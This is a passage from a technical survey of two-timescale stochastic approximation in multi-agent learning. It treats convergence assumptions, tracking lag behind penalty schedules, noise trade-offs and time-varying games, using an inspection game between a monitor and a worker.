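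The argument gives little information about any particular finite run. One standard step bounds the error from treating λ as constant. If λ stays within ρ of a constant for a time S, the policies end up at most LρSe^(LS) from where they would be if λ equaled that constant throughout. With L = 1 and S = 10, this bound is about 220,000ρ. Useful error bounds for finite runs and constant step sizes need different methods.

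### What goes wrong without each assumption

**Smoothness.** If a single parameter x has gradient −x³, the average motion leads to zero from any starting point, but finite steps may not. From x = 10 with step size α = 0.1, the first update gives −90 and the second gives about 72,800.

If the step sizes are α_n = 1/n², they sum to about 1.64. When no gradient estimate exceeds 1 in size, the policies can move at most that far from where they started, so they may stop before reaching h(λ). If α_n is constant, the sum of squares diverges, and the policies keep fluctuating near h(λ) instead of converging to it.

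Two linear recursions show how learning can diverge when the timescales are not separated. Let the agents' state x have drift v = −3λ − x, so that it moves toward h(λ) = −3λ, and let the parameter λ have drift g = 2λ + x. Once the agents have settled, g equals −λ, which brings the parameter to zero. But the 2λ term drives λ away from zero, and only the agents' response counteracts it. At equal speeds that response is too slow, and the pair spirals outward. In this example, the pair converges for any β/α below 1/2 if the steps are small. The theorem requires the ratio to tend to zero so that it can be applied without knowing the threshold.

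*Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) gives the practical example of actor-critic methods, in which a critic estimates how good the current policy is and an actor improves it. The combined system can be unstable when both update at the same speed but stable when the critic updates sufficiently faster than the actor.

More data will not correct a systematic error in the monitor's measurements. If they underestimate the violation rate by 0.05, the monitor's gradient is zero at p = 0.25 instead of 0.2. Vidyasagar's version of the theorem allows biased measurements, and noise whose variance grows during training, but only under further conditions on both.

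**Boundedness** is the awkward assumption because it concerns the outcome of training, so the developers can't check it beforehand. The proof requires the policies and the parameter to stay within a bounded region. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1 if the rule clips them, but the weights of a neural network have no natural limits.

A developer can enforce boundedness by projection, which moves any update that leaves an allowed region back into it. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) proves that such updates converge with probability one. The limit is an equilibrium of the projected system, so the developer still has to check whether the allowed region contains the intended equilibrium.

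The alternative is to prove boundedness. Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a test for a single recursion that takes the limit of v(rx)/r as r grows. If solutions of the limiting equation all converge to zero, the updates stay bounded, because far from the origin the original system behaves like the limiting one. The test fails when the gradients grow more slowly than x, since the limit is then zero everywhere. Vidyasagar instead proves boundedness using Lyapunov functions for the fast and slow equations. This approach also covers slow-growing gradients for a single recursion, but it works poorly when there are several equilibria.

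In the inspection game with plain gradients and a fixed penalty, each update widens the agents' loop by an amount proportional to α², where α is the step size. If the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the total widening is finite too. The agents still don't settle, and they keep circling on a loop whose size depends on chance and on where they started.

Borkar's 2024 paper covers such cases. At each λ, it replaces the single point h(λ) with the set of all long-run distributions of play that are possible in the frozen game. Each distribution gives the parameter its own average drift. The parameter then follows some path consistent with this set of drifts, but the theorem doesn't determine which one. Suppose a rule raises the penalty in proportion to how far the violation rate p exceeds 0.3. The rule does nothing at the equilibrium, where p = 0.2, but if play follows a loop where p swings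 between 0 and 0.4, it raises the penalty a third of the time. The penalty would then keep rising, although a prediction based only on h(λ) would have it stay constant.

If several equilibria attract play, each from its own region, *Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Controlled Markov noise* (Karmakar and Bhatnagar, 2015) offers a weaker theorem that requires h(λ) to be only a local attractor. The theorem also needs a strong condition, that the policies eventually stay in a bounded region from which the frozen game would lead to h(λ) for *every* value of λ, including values that training never visits. If λ has a wide range, there may be no such region.

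Dropping the assumption that the parameter λ settles weakens the theorem least. As long as everything stays bounded, the agents still track h(λ), but λ may cycle or converge to one of several rest points.

### Preset schedules

A schedule is the special case in which g does not depend on x. For example, if g = λ_end − λ, the parameter moves toward a chosen final value λ_end whatever the agents do. Assumption 7 then holds automatically, and by the theorem the agents converge to h(λ_end).

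The theorem's convergence guarantee is less reassuring than it sounds, because a reckless schedule can lead to the same final outcome. If h(λ_end) attracts play from every starting point, the agents eventually reach it whether λ rises slowly, rises quickly or jumps. OpenAI Five's team-spirit weight rose over one or two days and then stopped. Even if every assumption had held, the theorem could not have shown whether two days was better than two minutes. The speed of the change affects the tracking error along the way, but it affects the final outcome only when play can settle in more than one place.

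Under the schedule λ_n = 2.5 + 1.5 sin(ln n), the penalty swings between 1 and 4 forever, and each full swing takes about 535 times as many updates as the one before. With α_n = n^(−0.6), the penalty's speed relative to the agents tends to zero, so the tracking error does too. But λ_n does not converge, and neither does x_n, because it tracks h(λ_n), which keeps moving.

The agents can keep up with the penalty only if its swings get slower over time. If the penalty instead completes a swing every 100,000 updates forever while α_n keeps shrinking, the ratio in assumption 3 grows and the agents fall behind. Eventually they adapt so slowly that they respond only to the penalty's average over a whole swing. A developer who wants agents to follow a parameter that moves at a steady pace must keep α_n from shrinking to zero and accept an error that doesn't vanish.

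### Noise that depends on the policies

Assumption 4 suits agents that interact in independent rounds. In reinforcement learning, agents usually move through a sequence of states, and their current state affects the next one. If a violation today makes another violation easier tomorrow, consecutive measurements are correlated. Their long-run frequencies also depend on the policies, because a worker that violates more often spends more time in the states that follow violations.

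Mathematicians call a random sequence with this kind of memory a Markov chain, and a *controlled* Markov chain if the policies influence its transitions. Borkar's 2024 paper allows the latter. It lets the noise take finitely many values z, with transition probabilities that depend smoothly on x and λ. For every x and λ, the chain must be able to get from each value to every other. It then has a single set of long-run frequencies π_{x,λ}(z), and the theorem goes through with the gradient replaced by its average,

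v̄(x, λ) = Σ_z π_{x,λ}(z) · v(x, λ, z).

The reasoning resembles the main proof. As α shrinks, the policies barely change while the chain runs through its states many times, so the chain acts as a third, even faster layer. Assumption 6 now applies to v̄ and is harder to check, because a change of policy alters both the gradient in each state and the time spent there. The requirement that the chain can always reach every state also fails easily, because an agent that has stopped trying an action may never again see the states it leads to.

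Karmakar and Bhatnagar's theorem allows the noise to depend on the policy, to have several possible sets of long-run frequencies, and to take a continuum of values within a bounded region. Like Borkar, they assume that the iterates stay bounded.

Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove boundedness for Markov noise, without projection and without limiting the size of the noise. Their main step shows that, with probability one,

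‖x_n‖ ≤ K(1 + max_{m≤n}‖λ_m‖),

where K depends on the particular run. The fast variables can't outgrow the largest slow value so far. Earlier proofs tried to bound x_n by the *current* λ_n, which is more than one can show in this setting. With the inequality in hand, the zooming-out test of Borkar and Meyn works for both recursions. If λ grew without limit, the rescaled system would come to resemble a limiting system that pulls it back to zero, a contradiction. Convergence to (h(λ*), λ*) then follows much as before.

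Chandak, Haque and Bambos claimed the same convergence result earlier. Mahadevan and colleagues reject that claim because its proof infers boundedness in every run from boundedness on average. Their counterexample is a sequence whose nth term is √n with probability 1/n and zero otherwise. Its mean square is always 1, but if the terms are independent, the sequence reaches arbitrarily high values.

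The result assumes that the noise comes from one fixed Markov chain, which has memory but isn't influenced by the policies. This fits the paper's main application, which estimates the value of one policy from data that another, unchanging policy generates. It doesn't fit agents that gather data with the policies they are currently learning, and Mahadevan and colleagues leave actor-critic methods to future work. For multi-agent training, one can currently use the results of Borkar or of Karmakar and Bhatnagar, which allow policy-dependent noise but assume boundedness, or the result of Mahadevan and colleagues, which proves boundedness but only for noise that doesn't depend on the policies.

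### Zero-sum games with many states

The theorem applies even when no developer changes λ. In one such case, two agents play a zero-sum game that moves between states. In state s they choose actions a and b, agent 1 receives reward r(s, a, b), and the next state s′ is drawn from a distribution that depends on s, a and b. A reward k rounds ahead is weighted by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

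If each state had a known value V(s), the total reward agent 1 could expect from there on, every state would contain an ordinary one-shot game with payoffs

Q(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ · (average of V(s′)).

But V depends on how both agents will play later, and they are still learning. Suppose γ = 0.6, the reward is 1 and the next state is worth 5, so the payoff is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4. If learning raises the next state's value to 6, the payoff rises to 4.6 even though the rules of the game are the same.

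Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, make the value estimates the slow variable. Each agent i keeps an estimate ℓ_i(s, a) of what each of its own actions is worth against the opponent's present behaviour, and an estimate V_i(s) of what each state is worth. It plays action a with probability π_i(a|s) proportional to exp(ℓ_i(s, a)/T), where the temperature T sets how much it randomises. After receiving reward r and moving to s′, it updates

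ℓ_i(s, a) ← ℓ_i(s, a) + (α/π_i(a|s)) · (r + γV_i(s′) − ℓ_i(s, a))

V_i(s) ← V_i(s) + β · (Σ_a π_i(a|s)ℓ_i(s, a) − V_i(s)).

Dividing α by the action's probability compensates for actions that are rarely played, so an action played 5% of the time gets a step size of 20α, capped at 1. An agent needs to see only the state and its own reward, and need not know that an opponent exists.

In the theorem's terms, x is the list of all ℓ_i and λ is the list of all V_i. With V frozen, each state holds a fixed one-shot game that is not quite zero-sum, because the agents' separate value estimates need not cancel. Sayin and colleagues built a new Lyapunov function that allows for this mismatch and used it to show that the mismatch disappears. Once the agents have settled, V moves toward the equilibrium value of each one-shot game. Replacing the current values with these equilibrium values multiplies the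 distance between any two sets of values by at most γ, a result that goes back to Shapley. This contraction gives the attracting λ* of assumption 7.

If some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other, and T falls to a floor above zero, the theorem guarantees that the value estimates end up within a bounded distance of the equilibrium values. If the agents reach every state regardless of their actions, and T falls to zero slowly enough, the estimates converge to the equilibrium values. In both cases, the result for policies applies only to a weighted time average.

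The bounds can be very loose. For three actions per agent and γ = 0.6, the error bound is at best about 33 times the floor temperature. At γ = 0.99, it is about 44,000 times the floor temperature, and with rewards of at most 1 it rules out no possible error unless the floor is below roughly 0.005.

Sayin and colleagues also simulated random games with five states and three actions per agent, where the value estimates approached the equilibrium values under both sets of assumptions. But with the settings they used, the formula for the falling temperature lowers T from 0.07 to only 0.066 after a million visits to a state, and halving it would take about 10^98 visits. The close match in that case must be due more to the low starting temperature than to its decline. The two learning speeds were also fairly close. With α = c^(−0.9) and β = 1/c after c visits, the fast steps are only four times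 as large as the slow ones at a million visits. This modest separation was evidently enough, which is encouraging for practice, but the simulation hardly tests the limits that the theorem describes.

### Function approximation and a third speed

Keeping a separate estimate for every state is impossible when there are too many states to list. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, replace the list with a function that has a modest number of adjustable weights. Their method has two loops. The outer loop holds the values of future states still for a while. In the inner loop, fast weights w learn what each action is worth, and slow weights θ follow them by

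θ ← (1 − β)θ + βw.

Each agent computes its policy from θ, so this time the slow variable determines behaviour.

Chen and colleagues bound the Nash gap after a finite number of samples when the function is linear in its weights and some further assumptions hold. The Nash gap is the sum of what each agent could gain by switching alone to its best reply. The number of samples needed grows only polynomially, and the bound applies to the final policies rather than to an average. In both respects the result is stronger than that of Sayin and colleagues. The algorithm can also use a neural network in place of the linear function, but the theorem does not cover that case.

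*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) returns to separate estimates for every state and adds a third timescale. A fast critic estimates each action's value. An actor moves the policy toward the action that currently looks best, mixed with a fixed share ε of random exploration. A slow critic updates the values of the states. The actor's policy is thus a running average of best replies, and because the agents play this average, the guarantee covers their current policies.

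*Multi Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2021) extends the general theorem to any number of speeds. Each layer must have an equilibrium that it converges to from any starting point when all the slower layers are held fixed. Donmez and colleagues can use a similar structure in two-agent zero-sum games, for which they outline the proof and rely on earlier results. Their main contribution concerns games in which any number of agents share the same reward. The slowest layer in these games can have many resting points with different values, so assumption 7 fails. Donmez and colleagues instead show that the value estimates rise almost steadily, with any later falls shrinking to zero. Since the estimates are bounded, they converge. The agents reach an approximate equilibrium, but there is no guarantee that it is a good one.

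The theorem makes demanding assumptions, including that every state can follow every other in a single round, whatever the agents do. This rules out board games. The final Nash gap is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² times the largest absolute reward. With an exploration rate of ε = 0.01 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 2 at γ = 0.9, where no total payoff exceeds 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, which is the largest gap possible.

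For shared-reward games, the step sizes must also satisfy two inequalities. If the fast critic's step size is n^(−a) and the actor's is n^(−b), then b must be at least 1.5a and a + b must exceed 1.5, so b must exceed 0.9. The slow critic's step size is 1/n, so after a million updates the actor's step size is less than four times the slow critic's. A tenfold ratio takes more than ten billion updates.

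This leaves a developer little room to adjust a penalty while such agents learn. The penalty would form a fourth layer, whose steps would have to shrink faster than 1/n but still add up to infinity. Steps of 1/(n ln n) meet both conditions, but they add up to only about 0.4 between the millionth and the billionth update.

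## How slow the change must be

The two-timescale theorem requires only that β/α tend to zero. It doesn't determine how fast a penalty can rise in a run of fixed length, or how far behind the agents will be while it rises. For agents that reliably settle when λ is fixed, a short calculation mostly answers both questions.

### The lag behind a moving equilibrium

Suppose that with λ held fixed, every update multiplies the agents' distance from h(λ) by at most 1 − αμ, as roughly happens in a strongly monotone game with small steps. Let λ change by at most δ per update, and let ℓ be the steepest slope of the equilibrium map, so that h(λ) moves by at most ℓδ per update. If e_n is the tracking error after n updates, and noise is left out for now, then

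e_{n+1} ≤ (1 − αμ)e_n + ℓδ.

Applying this repeatedly gives

e_n ≤ (1 − αμ)^n · e_0 + ℓδ/(αμ).

The initial error decays to zero, leaving the lag ℓδ/(αμ). The slope of the equilibrium checking rate in the inspection game at λ = 1 gives ℓ = 0.25. With αμ = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, the lag is then at most 0.0025.

The quantity 1/(αμ), here 1,000 updates, is roughly how long the agents take to forget where they were. The lag is the distance the equilibrium travels in that time. A single policy number following a steadily moving target trails it by exactly this much, so nobody can improve the bound in general. Doubling the speed doubles the lag, and no threshold separates "slow enough" from "too fast". (Where h itself jumps, ℓ is infinite and no speed is slow enough.)

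The bound on the lag depends on the speed of h(λ), not of λ. At a constant δ = 0.00001, raising the penalty from 1 to 4 takes 300,000 updates. The slope of the checking rate falls from 0.25 to 0.04 as the penalty rises, so the later part of that schedule is slower than necessary. The equilibrium checking rate changes by only 0.3 in total. A schedule that changes it by 0.0000025 per update, starting at δ = 0.00001 and speeding up, finishes in 120,000 updates with the same bound on the lag.

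### Jumping and then waiting

A developer who only cares about the final policies can reach them much faster by moving λ straight to its final value. The error then starts at 0.3 and is multiplied by 0.999 at each update. It falls below 0.0025 after about 4,800 updates, a twenty-fifth as many as the even schedule needs.

The available theorem for noisy agents guarantees only slower convergence. *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes* (Lamouri, Baudry and Gast, 2026) proves that the starting error's contribution to the *squared* tracking error is multiplied by at most 1 − αμ at each update. At αμ = 0.001, this contribution takes about 4,600 updates to fall a hundredfold, which is a tenfold fall in distance. At this rate, the jump of 0.3 needs about 9,600 updates, still far fewer than the ramp takes.

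Changing the penalty in one jump causes a large error while the agents adapt, and any evaluation during that time would measure policies that are at equilibrium under neither the old penalty nor the new one. Jumping also works only if play converges to the new equilibrium from where it was under the old penalty.

A parameter can also be changed in small jumps, with a wait after each. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound that applies to this schedule in two-player zero-sum games where each player's payoff curves downward in its own policy with strength at least μ. Error here means what a player could gain by switching policy. If the players face each game for at least 2/(αμ) updates before it changes, the bound on their total squared error grows with the sum of the squared jumps of the equilibrium,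 plus a similar sum for the changes in the gradients and a fixed starting term. One jump of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the sum of squared jumps, while thirty jumps of 0.01 add only 0.003. With αμ = 0.001, the players need 2,000 updates at each value, so thirty steps take 60,000 updates.

### A rising penalty in the inspection game

The regularised inspection game with τ = 0.1 shows how a lag appears in behaviour. One unit of learning time is 1/α updates, or 100 updates at α = 0.01. The penalty starts at λ = 1 and rises by 0.01 per unit, or 0.0001 per update.

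Write z for the difference between the agents' policies and h(λ). With small steps, z changes at the rate Jz − 0.01h′(λ), where J is the matrix of gradient slopes at the equilibrium. The circling that the start of the ramp sets off dies away, and z settles near the value that makes this rate zero, z ≈ 0.01J⁻¹h′(λ). At λ = 1 the equilibrium moves by h′ = (−0.026, −0.256) per unit of penalty, and the result is

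z ≈ (−0.0025, +0.0003).

The violation rate is about 0.0025 below its equilibrium of 0.2015, and the checking rate is almost exactly on target.

The rising penalty mainly lowers the equilibrium checking rate, but the lag appears in the violations because of the monitor's gradient. To keep up with the equilibrium, the checking rate has to fall by about 0.0025 per unit of time, and the monitor checks less only when checking lowers its expected payoff. Violations must therefore stay about 0.0025 below the level at which checking would break even. At λ = 4 the gap is down to 0.0004 because the equilibrium checking rate is moving more slowly. Once the penalty stops rising, the equilibrium stops moving and the remaining gap halves about every 900 updates.

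Adding up the shortfall over the whole rise from 1 to 4 gives about 31 violations, if the agents play one round per update. A ramp of 30,000 updates has about 5,400 violations in total, so the saving is around 0.6%. A ramp ten times as slow also saves about 31, spread over ten times as many updates. Even the sudden jump in the original game saved about 30 before the checking rate reached its new equilibrium: the violation rate was about 0.2 lower for about 150 updates. In each case the saving is roughly the total fall in the checking rate divided by α, and the schedule only decides when it arrives. (This is separate from the permanent fall from 0.2 to 0.171 that the regulariser causes.)

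A developer is unlikely to notice an effect this small, because telling a rate of 0.199 from one of 0.2015 at two standard errors takes about 100,000 sampled rounds. But the effect grows in proportion to the speed of the change. At a speed of 0.1 per unit of time, the shortfall is about 0.025 at first, more than a tenth of the violation rate and enough to make an evaluation in the middle of the ramp misleading.

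The general bound allows a lag more than ten times as large because it depends only on the weak regularisation, μ = 0.1, and does not account for how strongly each agent reacts to the other.

### Noise, and when slowing down stops helping

Noisy gradients add a second source of error, which slowing λ does not reduce. If each gradient estimate has variance σ², a constant step size α leaves a single policy number scattered around its target with variance of about ασ²/(2μ). For α = 0.01, μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.22, roughly ninety times the lag of 0.0025 in the first example. Slowing λ further in that case would take more updates without noticeably reducing the total error.

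A smaller α reduces the scatter and lengthens the lag. The sum of the two squared errors is

ασ²/(2μ) + (ℓδ)²/(αμ)²,

and it is smallest when α³ = 4ℓ²δ²/(μσ²). In the example that gives α ≈ 0.0006. The lag rises to 0.04, the scatter falls to 0.056, and the typical total error is about 0.07 instead of 0.22. The best α is proportional to δ^(2/3), and so is the squared error that it leaves. Halving the typical error therefore means moving λ eight times as slowly and cutting α by a factor of four.

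Lamouri and colleagues find the same trade-off in a far more general setting. A rule that responds to the agents may move λ, the updates may be nonlinear, and the noise may have memory that depends on the current policies. They assume that everything stays in a bounded region and that the agents' average motion is strongly monotone. Once the starting error has gone, the mean squared tracking error is at most of order

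α + β²/α².

If the parameter also settles when the agents track it perfectly, its squared error has a bound of the same order. The β²/α² term is again the squared lag, because λ moves by an amount proportional to β in each update and the agents need on the order of 1/α updates to respond.

With α = 0.01, and with all the constants that depend on the particular game left out, the expression takes these values:

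| β | β/α | β²/α² | α + β²/α² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

Reducing β from 0.005 to 0.001 makes the expression thirteen times smaller. Reducing β another tenfold only halves the expression, and the parameter then needs ten times as many updates to reach its final value. The turning point is β = α^(3/2), which is 0.001 here. Below it the α term dominates, and only a smaller α or less noisy gradients will help. The omitted constants could easily move the turning point by a factor of ten, so the table shows the rough shape of the trade-off, not the error in any actual game.

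Lamouri and colleagues show that the bound is tight for β ≤ α^(3/2) by constructing a system in which both squared errors are at least proportional to α, however small β is. They leave open whether the β²/α² error actually occurs for a parameter that settles. It appears in their simulation of an agent that follows λ while λ moves away from it at a nearly constant speed, but this breaks their condition on the slow variable. They found no example that meets the condition, and I suspect there may be none, since a parameter near its resting point has little average motion for the agent to lag behind. The lag calculation shows that the error does occur for a preset ramp.

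Averaging many runs removes the scatter but not all of the error. The same paper proves that the *average* position of the agents and of the parameter can also be off by an amount of order α + β²/α². At α = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, again ignoring constants, individual runs would be off by about 0.1 and their average by about 0.01.

The parameter's error is smaller in linear systems. Lamouri and colleagues cite a squared error of order β + α² for it, which is 0.0002 at the same step sizes instead of 0.01. Butyrin, Rubtsov and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Approximation for Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation*, find that with shrinking steps, each variable's squared error is proportional to its own step size. The error is larger in nonlinear systems because, if the rule that updates λ responds nonlinearly to the agents, their random fluctuations don't cancel and push λ steadily in one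 direction.

### Rates with shrinking steps

Shrinking steps drive the remaining error to zero, at a rate that depends on how fast they shrink. Let α_k = k^(−a) at update k, with a between 1/2 and 1, and let β_k be proportional to 1/k. The sum α_k + β_k²/α_k² is then of order k^(−a) + k^(−2+2a), and the two terms shrink at the same rate when a = 2/3. This gives a mean squared error of order k^(−2/3), the rate that Doan proved for nonlinear systems in which both the agents and the parameter settle strongly enough. According to the survey of earlier work in *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, Chandak later proved a rate of k^(−a) for every a in this range.

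In theory, reducing squared error a hundredfold takes 1,000 times as many updates under Doan's rate, but only about 170 times as many under Chandak's with a = 0.9. At a = 0.9, however, the speeds of the fast and slow updates barely separate in a run of realistic length, so the constants hidden in the rates matter a great deal.

Mean squared error is an average over possible runs, whereas a developer usually has one. The paper on projected updates gives a guarantee for individual runs: with a = 2/3, the tracking error in almost every run eventually stays below a constant times k^(−1/3)·√(ln k). Apart from the logarithm this matches Doan's rate, although the constant differs from run to run and nobody knows it in advance. The paper also proves a faster rate, k^(−1/2)·ln k, when λ ends up pressed against a limit and h(λ) is constant there, as it would be if a rule pushed a single penalty up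 to its legal maximum and kept pushing. The agents then have a fixed target and only their own noise to deal with. (This rate needs a different choice of α_k, proportional to (ln k)/k.)

A rate of k^(−1) for the parameter would be better still, and it is the limit set by the parameter's own noise even if the agents track perfectly. Chandak conjectured that k^(−a) is the best possible rate without extra assumptions. Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in a paper also called *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, show that whether this holds depends on how smooth the rule for λ is. They use a simplified model of the system near its resting point. The rule's response to the agents' tracking error x has a part proportional to x and a remainder no larger than a constant times ‖x‖^(1+ρ), where ρ is between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0 the rule may have a kink, like |x|, and at ρ = 1 it is smooth with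 ordinary curvature, like x².

The parameter's mean squared error is then at most of order

k^(−1) + k^(−a(1+ρ)),

so the fast rate holds whenever a(1 + ρ) ≥ 1. Take a = 0.6. A smooth rule has a(1 + ρ) = 1.2 and gets the fast rate. A kinked rule has 0.6, and after a million updates the two expressions are about 0.000001 and 0.00025. A rule that raises the penalty in proportion to the violation rate's distance above a target, and ignores distances below it, has exactly such a kink. If the equilibrium violation rate sits at the target, upward fluctuations raise the penalty and downward ones don't lower it, and the resulting push fades only as fast as the fluctuations do. The agents' own tracking error is of order k^(−a) in mean square whatever ρ is.

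Sarkar and Aggarwal prove with a one-dimensional example that the slower rate can occur below the threshold. In the simplified model, they restore the k^(−1) rate for every ρ by keeping a running estimate of the unwanted push, updated at a speed between α and β, and subtracting it from the parameter's updates. This correction requires measuring the remainder separately, which in practice means knowing where the agents' equilibrium is. Developers generally don't know this.

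The theorem also requires that λ not move too slowly. If β_k = β_0/k and λ is pulled toward its resting point with strength b, its initial error shrinks like k^(−bβ_0), and the condition is bβ_0 > 1/2. At bβ_0 = 0.1, halving the remaining error takes about a thousand times as many updates as have already passed.

### Games that keep drifting

None of the rates above for shrinking steps covers a parameter that never settles, such as a cost of checking that follows the price of computing power. For these cases the useful quantity is the total movement of the equilibrium over T rounds,

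V(T) = Σ ‖h(λ_{t+1}) − h(λ_t)‖.

Raising the penalty from 1 to 4 in the original inspection game adds 0.3 to V, however fast or slowly it happens. If the penalty rises from 1 to 4 and returns to 1 every 100,000 updates, V grows by 0.6 per cycle, so it grows in proportion to T. Under the schedule λ_n = 2.5 + 1.5 sin(ln n), whose cycles keep getting longer, V is only about 1.3 after the first million updates.

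Duvocelle and colleagues bound the tracking error in terms of V for strongly monotone games. Their result allows noisy but unbiased gradients and assumes nothing about what makes the game change. If V(T) grows no faster than T^r and the agents use steps proportional to t^(−(1−r)/3), the average squared tracking error is of order T^(−(1−r)/3), which tends to zero whenever r is below 1. For r close to 0, as with the lengthening swings, halving this error takes about eight times as many rounds. At r = 1/2 it takes 64 times as many. At r = 1, the equilibrium can keep moving at a constant speed, and the bound no longer tends to zero.

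The lag calculation suggests a better rate, T^(−2(1−r)/3), for an equilibrium that moves evenly. Duvocelle's bound is weaker partly because it also covers equilibria that move only in a few jumps.

Another theorem in the same paper covers games that approach a fixed limit. It assumes that the gradients approach those of the limiting game at the rate t^(−r), where r now measures how fast the changes fade. If the limiting game is strictly monotone, meaning that its gradients pull any two different policy profiles together, though perhaps not at a fixed rate, then the current policies converge to its equilibrium with probability one. The step sizes must be proportional to t^(−p), where p is at most 1 and greater than both 1/2 and 1 − r. Step sizes of 1/t work for every positive r.

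According to the two theorems, step sizes should shrink faster than t^(−1/2) if the game settles, so that errors made while it was still changing have a finite total effect, but no faster than t^(−1/3) if the game keeps drifting, so that the agents stay responsive. A developer who doesn't yet know whether the parameter will stop changing can't satisfy both conditions.

If each agent sees only its own payoff, tracking is slower. Dong and colleagues list Duvocelle's rate for this case as T^(−(1−r)/5), so at r near 0, halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds. They also claim a much faster rate for games that are only monotone, which simplifies to T^(−2(1−r)/3). I would not rely on that comparison, because at r = 0 their rate becomes T^(−2/3), which is faster than the T^(−1/4) they prove for monotone games that don't change. The two rates almost certainly measure different things.

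### Zero-sum games that change every round

Without strong monotonicity, distance to equilibrium can be a poor measure of performance. Suppose an agent receives a reward of λ for one action and nothing for another. As λ passes from −0.001 to 0.001, the equilibrium jumps from never choosing the first action to always choosing it, yet an agent that fails to react loses only 0.001 per round. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a sequence of T games whose exact equilibria move by at least T/2 in total, while some sequence of approximate equilibria hardly moves. They therefore measure performance by the Nash gap, which here is the larger of the two players' possible gains from switching strategies. To measure how much the games change, they add the total movement of a sequence of approximate equilibria to a penalty for its approximation error, and use the sequence that makes this sum smallest.

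The learning rule is optimistic gradient descent, in which each player treats its latest gradient as a forecast of the next one. In a fixed zero-sum game this damps the circling, much as the extra-gradient method does. In a changing game with payoff matrix A_t in round t, both players can keep one constant step size, chosen from the largest size the matrices reach, and the sum of the squared Nash gaps is at most of order

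1 + (movement of the approximate equilibria) + Σ ‖A_{t+1} − A_t‖².

If both sums grow more slowly than T, the average gap tends to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the gap exceeds any chosen size. A slow, steady change in the payoffs adds little to the last term. For example, a change of size 1 spread evenly over 10,000 rounds adds 0.0001. To use the result in the inspection game, the developers would have to multiply the monitor's rewards by 1 + λ as the penalty changes, because the game is zero-sum only after that rescaling.

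For potential games under ordinary gradient updates, the same paper gives a bound that depends on how much the common score Φ can fall from one round to the next, summed over all rounds. A similar result is unlikely for general games, because even when the game is fixed, a standard conjecture in complexity theory implies that no efficient method can keep the players' total losses, relative to the best reply in each round, from growing in proportion to T.

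### Periodic games and misleading averages

In a fixed zero-sum game, the time average of play approaches equilibrium even if the agents' strategies keep cycling around it. Anagnostides and colleagues describe these classical results as "of little use beyond static games", and the inspection game shows why. Suppose the penalty is 1 for half the time and 4 for the other half, and the agents track the equilibrium perfectly. The average checking rate is then 0.35, which is not the equilibrium rate for either penalty.

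Averages can mislead even when the equilibrium stays put. Take the original inspection game at λ = 1, without the regulariser, and let the developers multiply all rewards by a factor that alternates between 1 and 3. This changes how fast the agents learn but not what is best for them, so the equilibrium violation rate is 0.2 throughout. Let the factor be 1 for 222 updates and then 3 for 74 updates, over and over. In each of these periods the agents complete half a loop. If they start with violations at 0.2 and checking below 0.5, violations are above 0.2 in every long period and below it in every short one. For a loop on which the violation rate swings between 0 and 0.4, the running average levels off at about 0.26. (This ignores the slow outward spiral that finite steps cause.)

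The monitor's rises and falls still cancel over a loop, but it learns three times as fast in the short periods, so a smaller number of updates below 0.2 offsets a larger number above it. This effect depends on the rewards changing in step with the loops. If the rewards changed far more slowly, each loop would average 0.2 as before.

Optimistic updates don't reliably help in periodic games. The payoff matrix never stops changing, so the last term in Anagnostides and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to T and the bound gives no useful guarantee. The forecasts also keep going wrong because each one is based on a game that has since changed. Anagnostides and colleagues report that Feng and colleagues (2023) found certain changing games, without limits on the policies, in which the extra-gradient method converges and the optimistic one doesn't, although the two behave alike in fixed games.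 Extra-gradient takes both its trial step and its actual step in the current game, so its look-ahead is never out of date.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games*, instead let only one player learn gradually, while the other plays an exact best response in every round. The learner uses mirror descent, a family of methods that includes plain gradient updates, with shrinking steps. Its loss against the worst possible opponent approaches the lowest that the current game allows if the game either changes periodically while the learner's equilibrium strategy stays the same, or approaches a limit. In simulations of a game with 100 actions for one player and 200 for the other, plus a disturbance that faded over time, the method converged with shrinking steps but not with constant ones.

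The result gives no comparable guarantee for the best responder. If the monitor learned this way against a best-responding worker, its checking rate could approach q* while the worker kept switching between always violating and always complying.

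## Parameters adjusted in response to the agents

A preset schedule ignores the agents, but developers usually don't. They measure the agents' behaviour, change λ because of what they measured, let the agents adapt, and measure again. For λ to settle as well as the agents, the slow equation of the two-timescale theorem,

dλ/dt = g(h(λ), λ)

must have an equilibrium that attracts λ.

With a single parameter, stability mostly requires that the right-hand side fall as λ rises near a resting point, after the agents have responded. For example, if a developer raises a penalty whenever violations exceed a target, the rule is stable only if a higher penalty leads to fewer violations at equilibrium. If it led to more, each correction would enlarge the error. There must also be a resting point for λ to reach, and the inspection game may not have one.

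### Charging agents for the costs they impose on others

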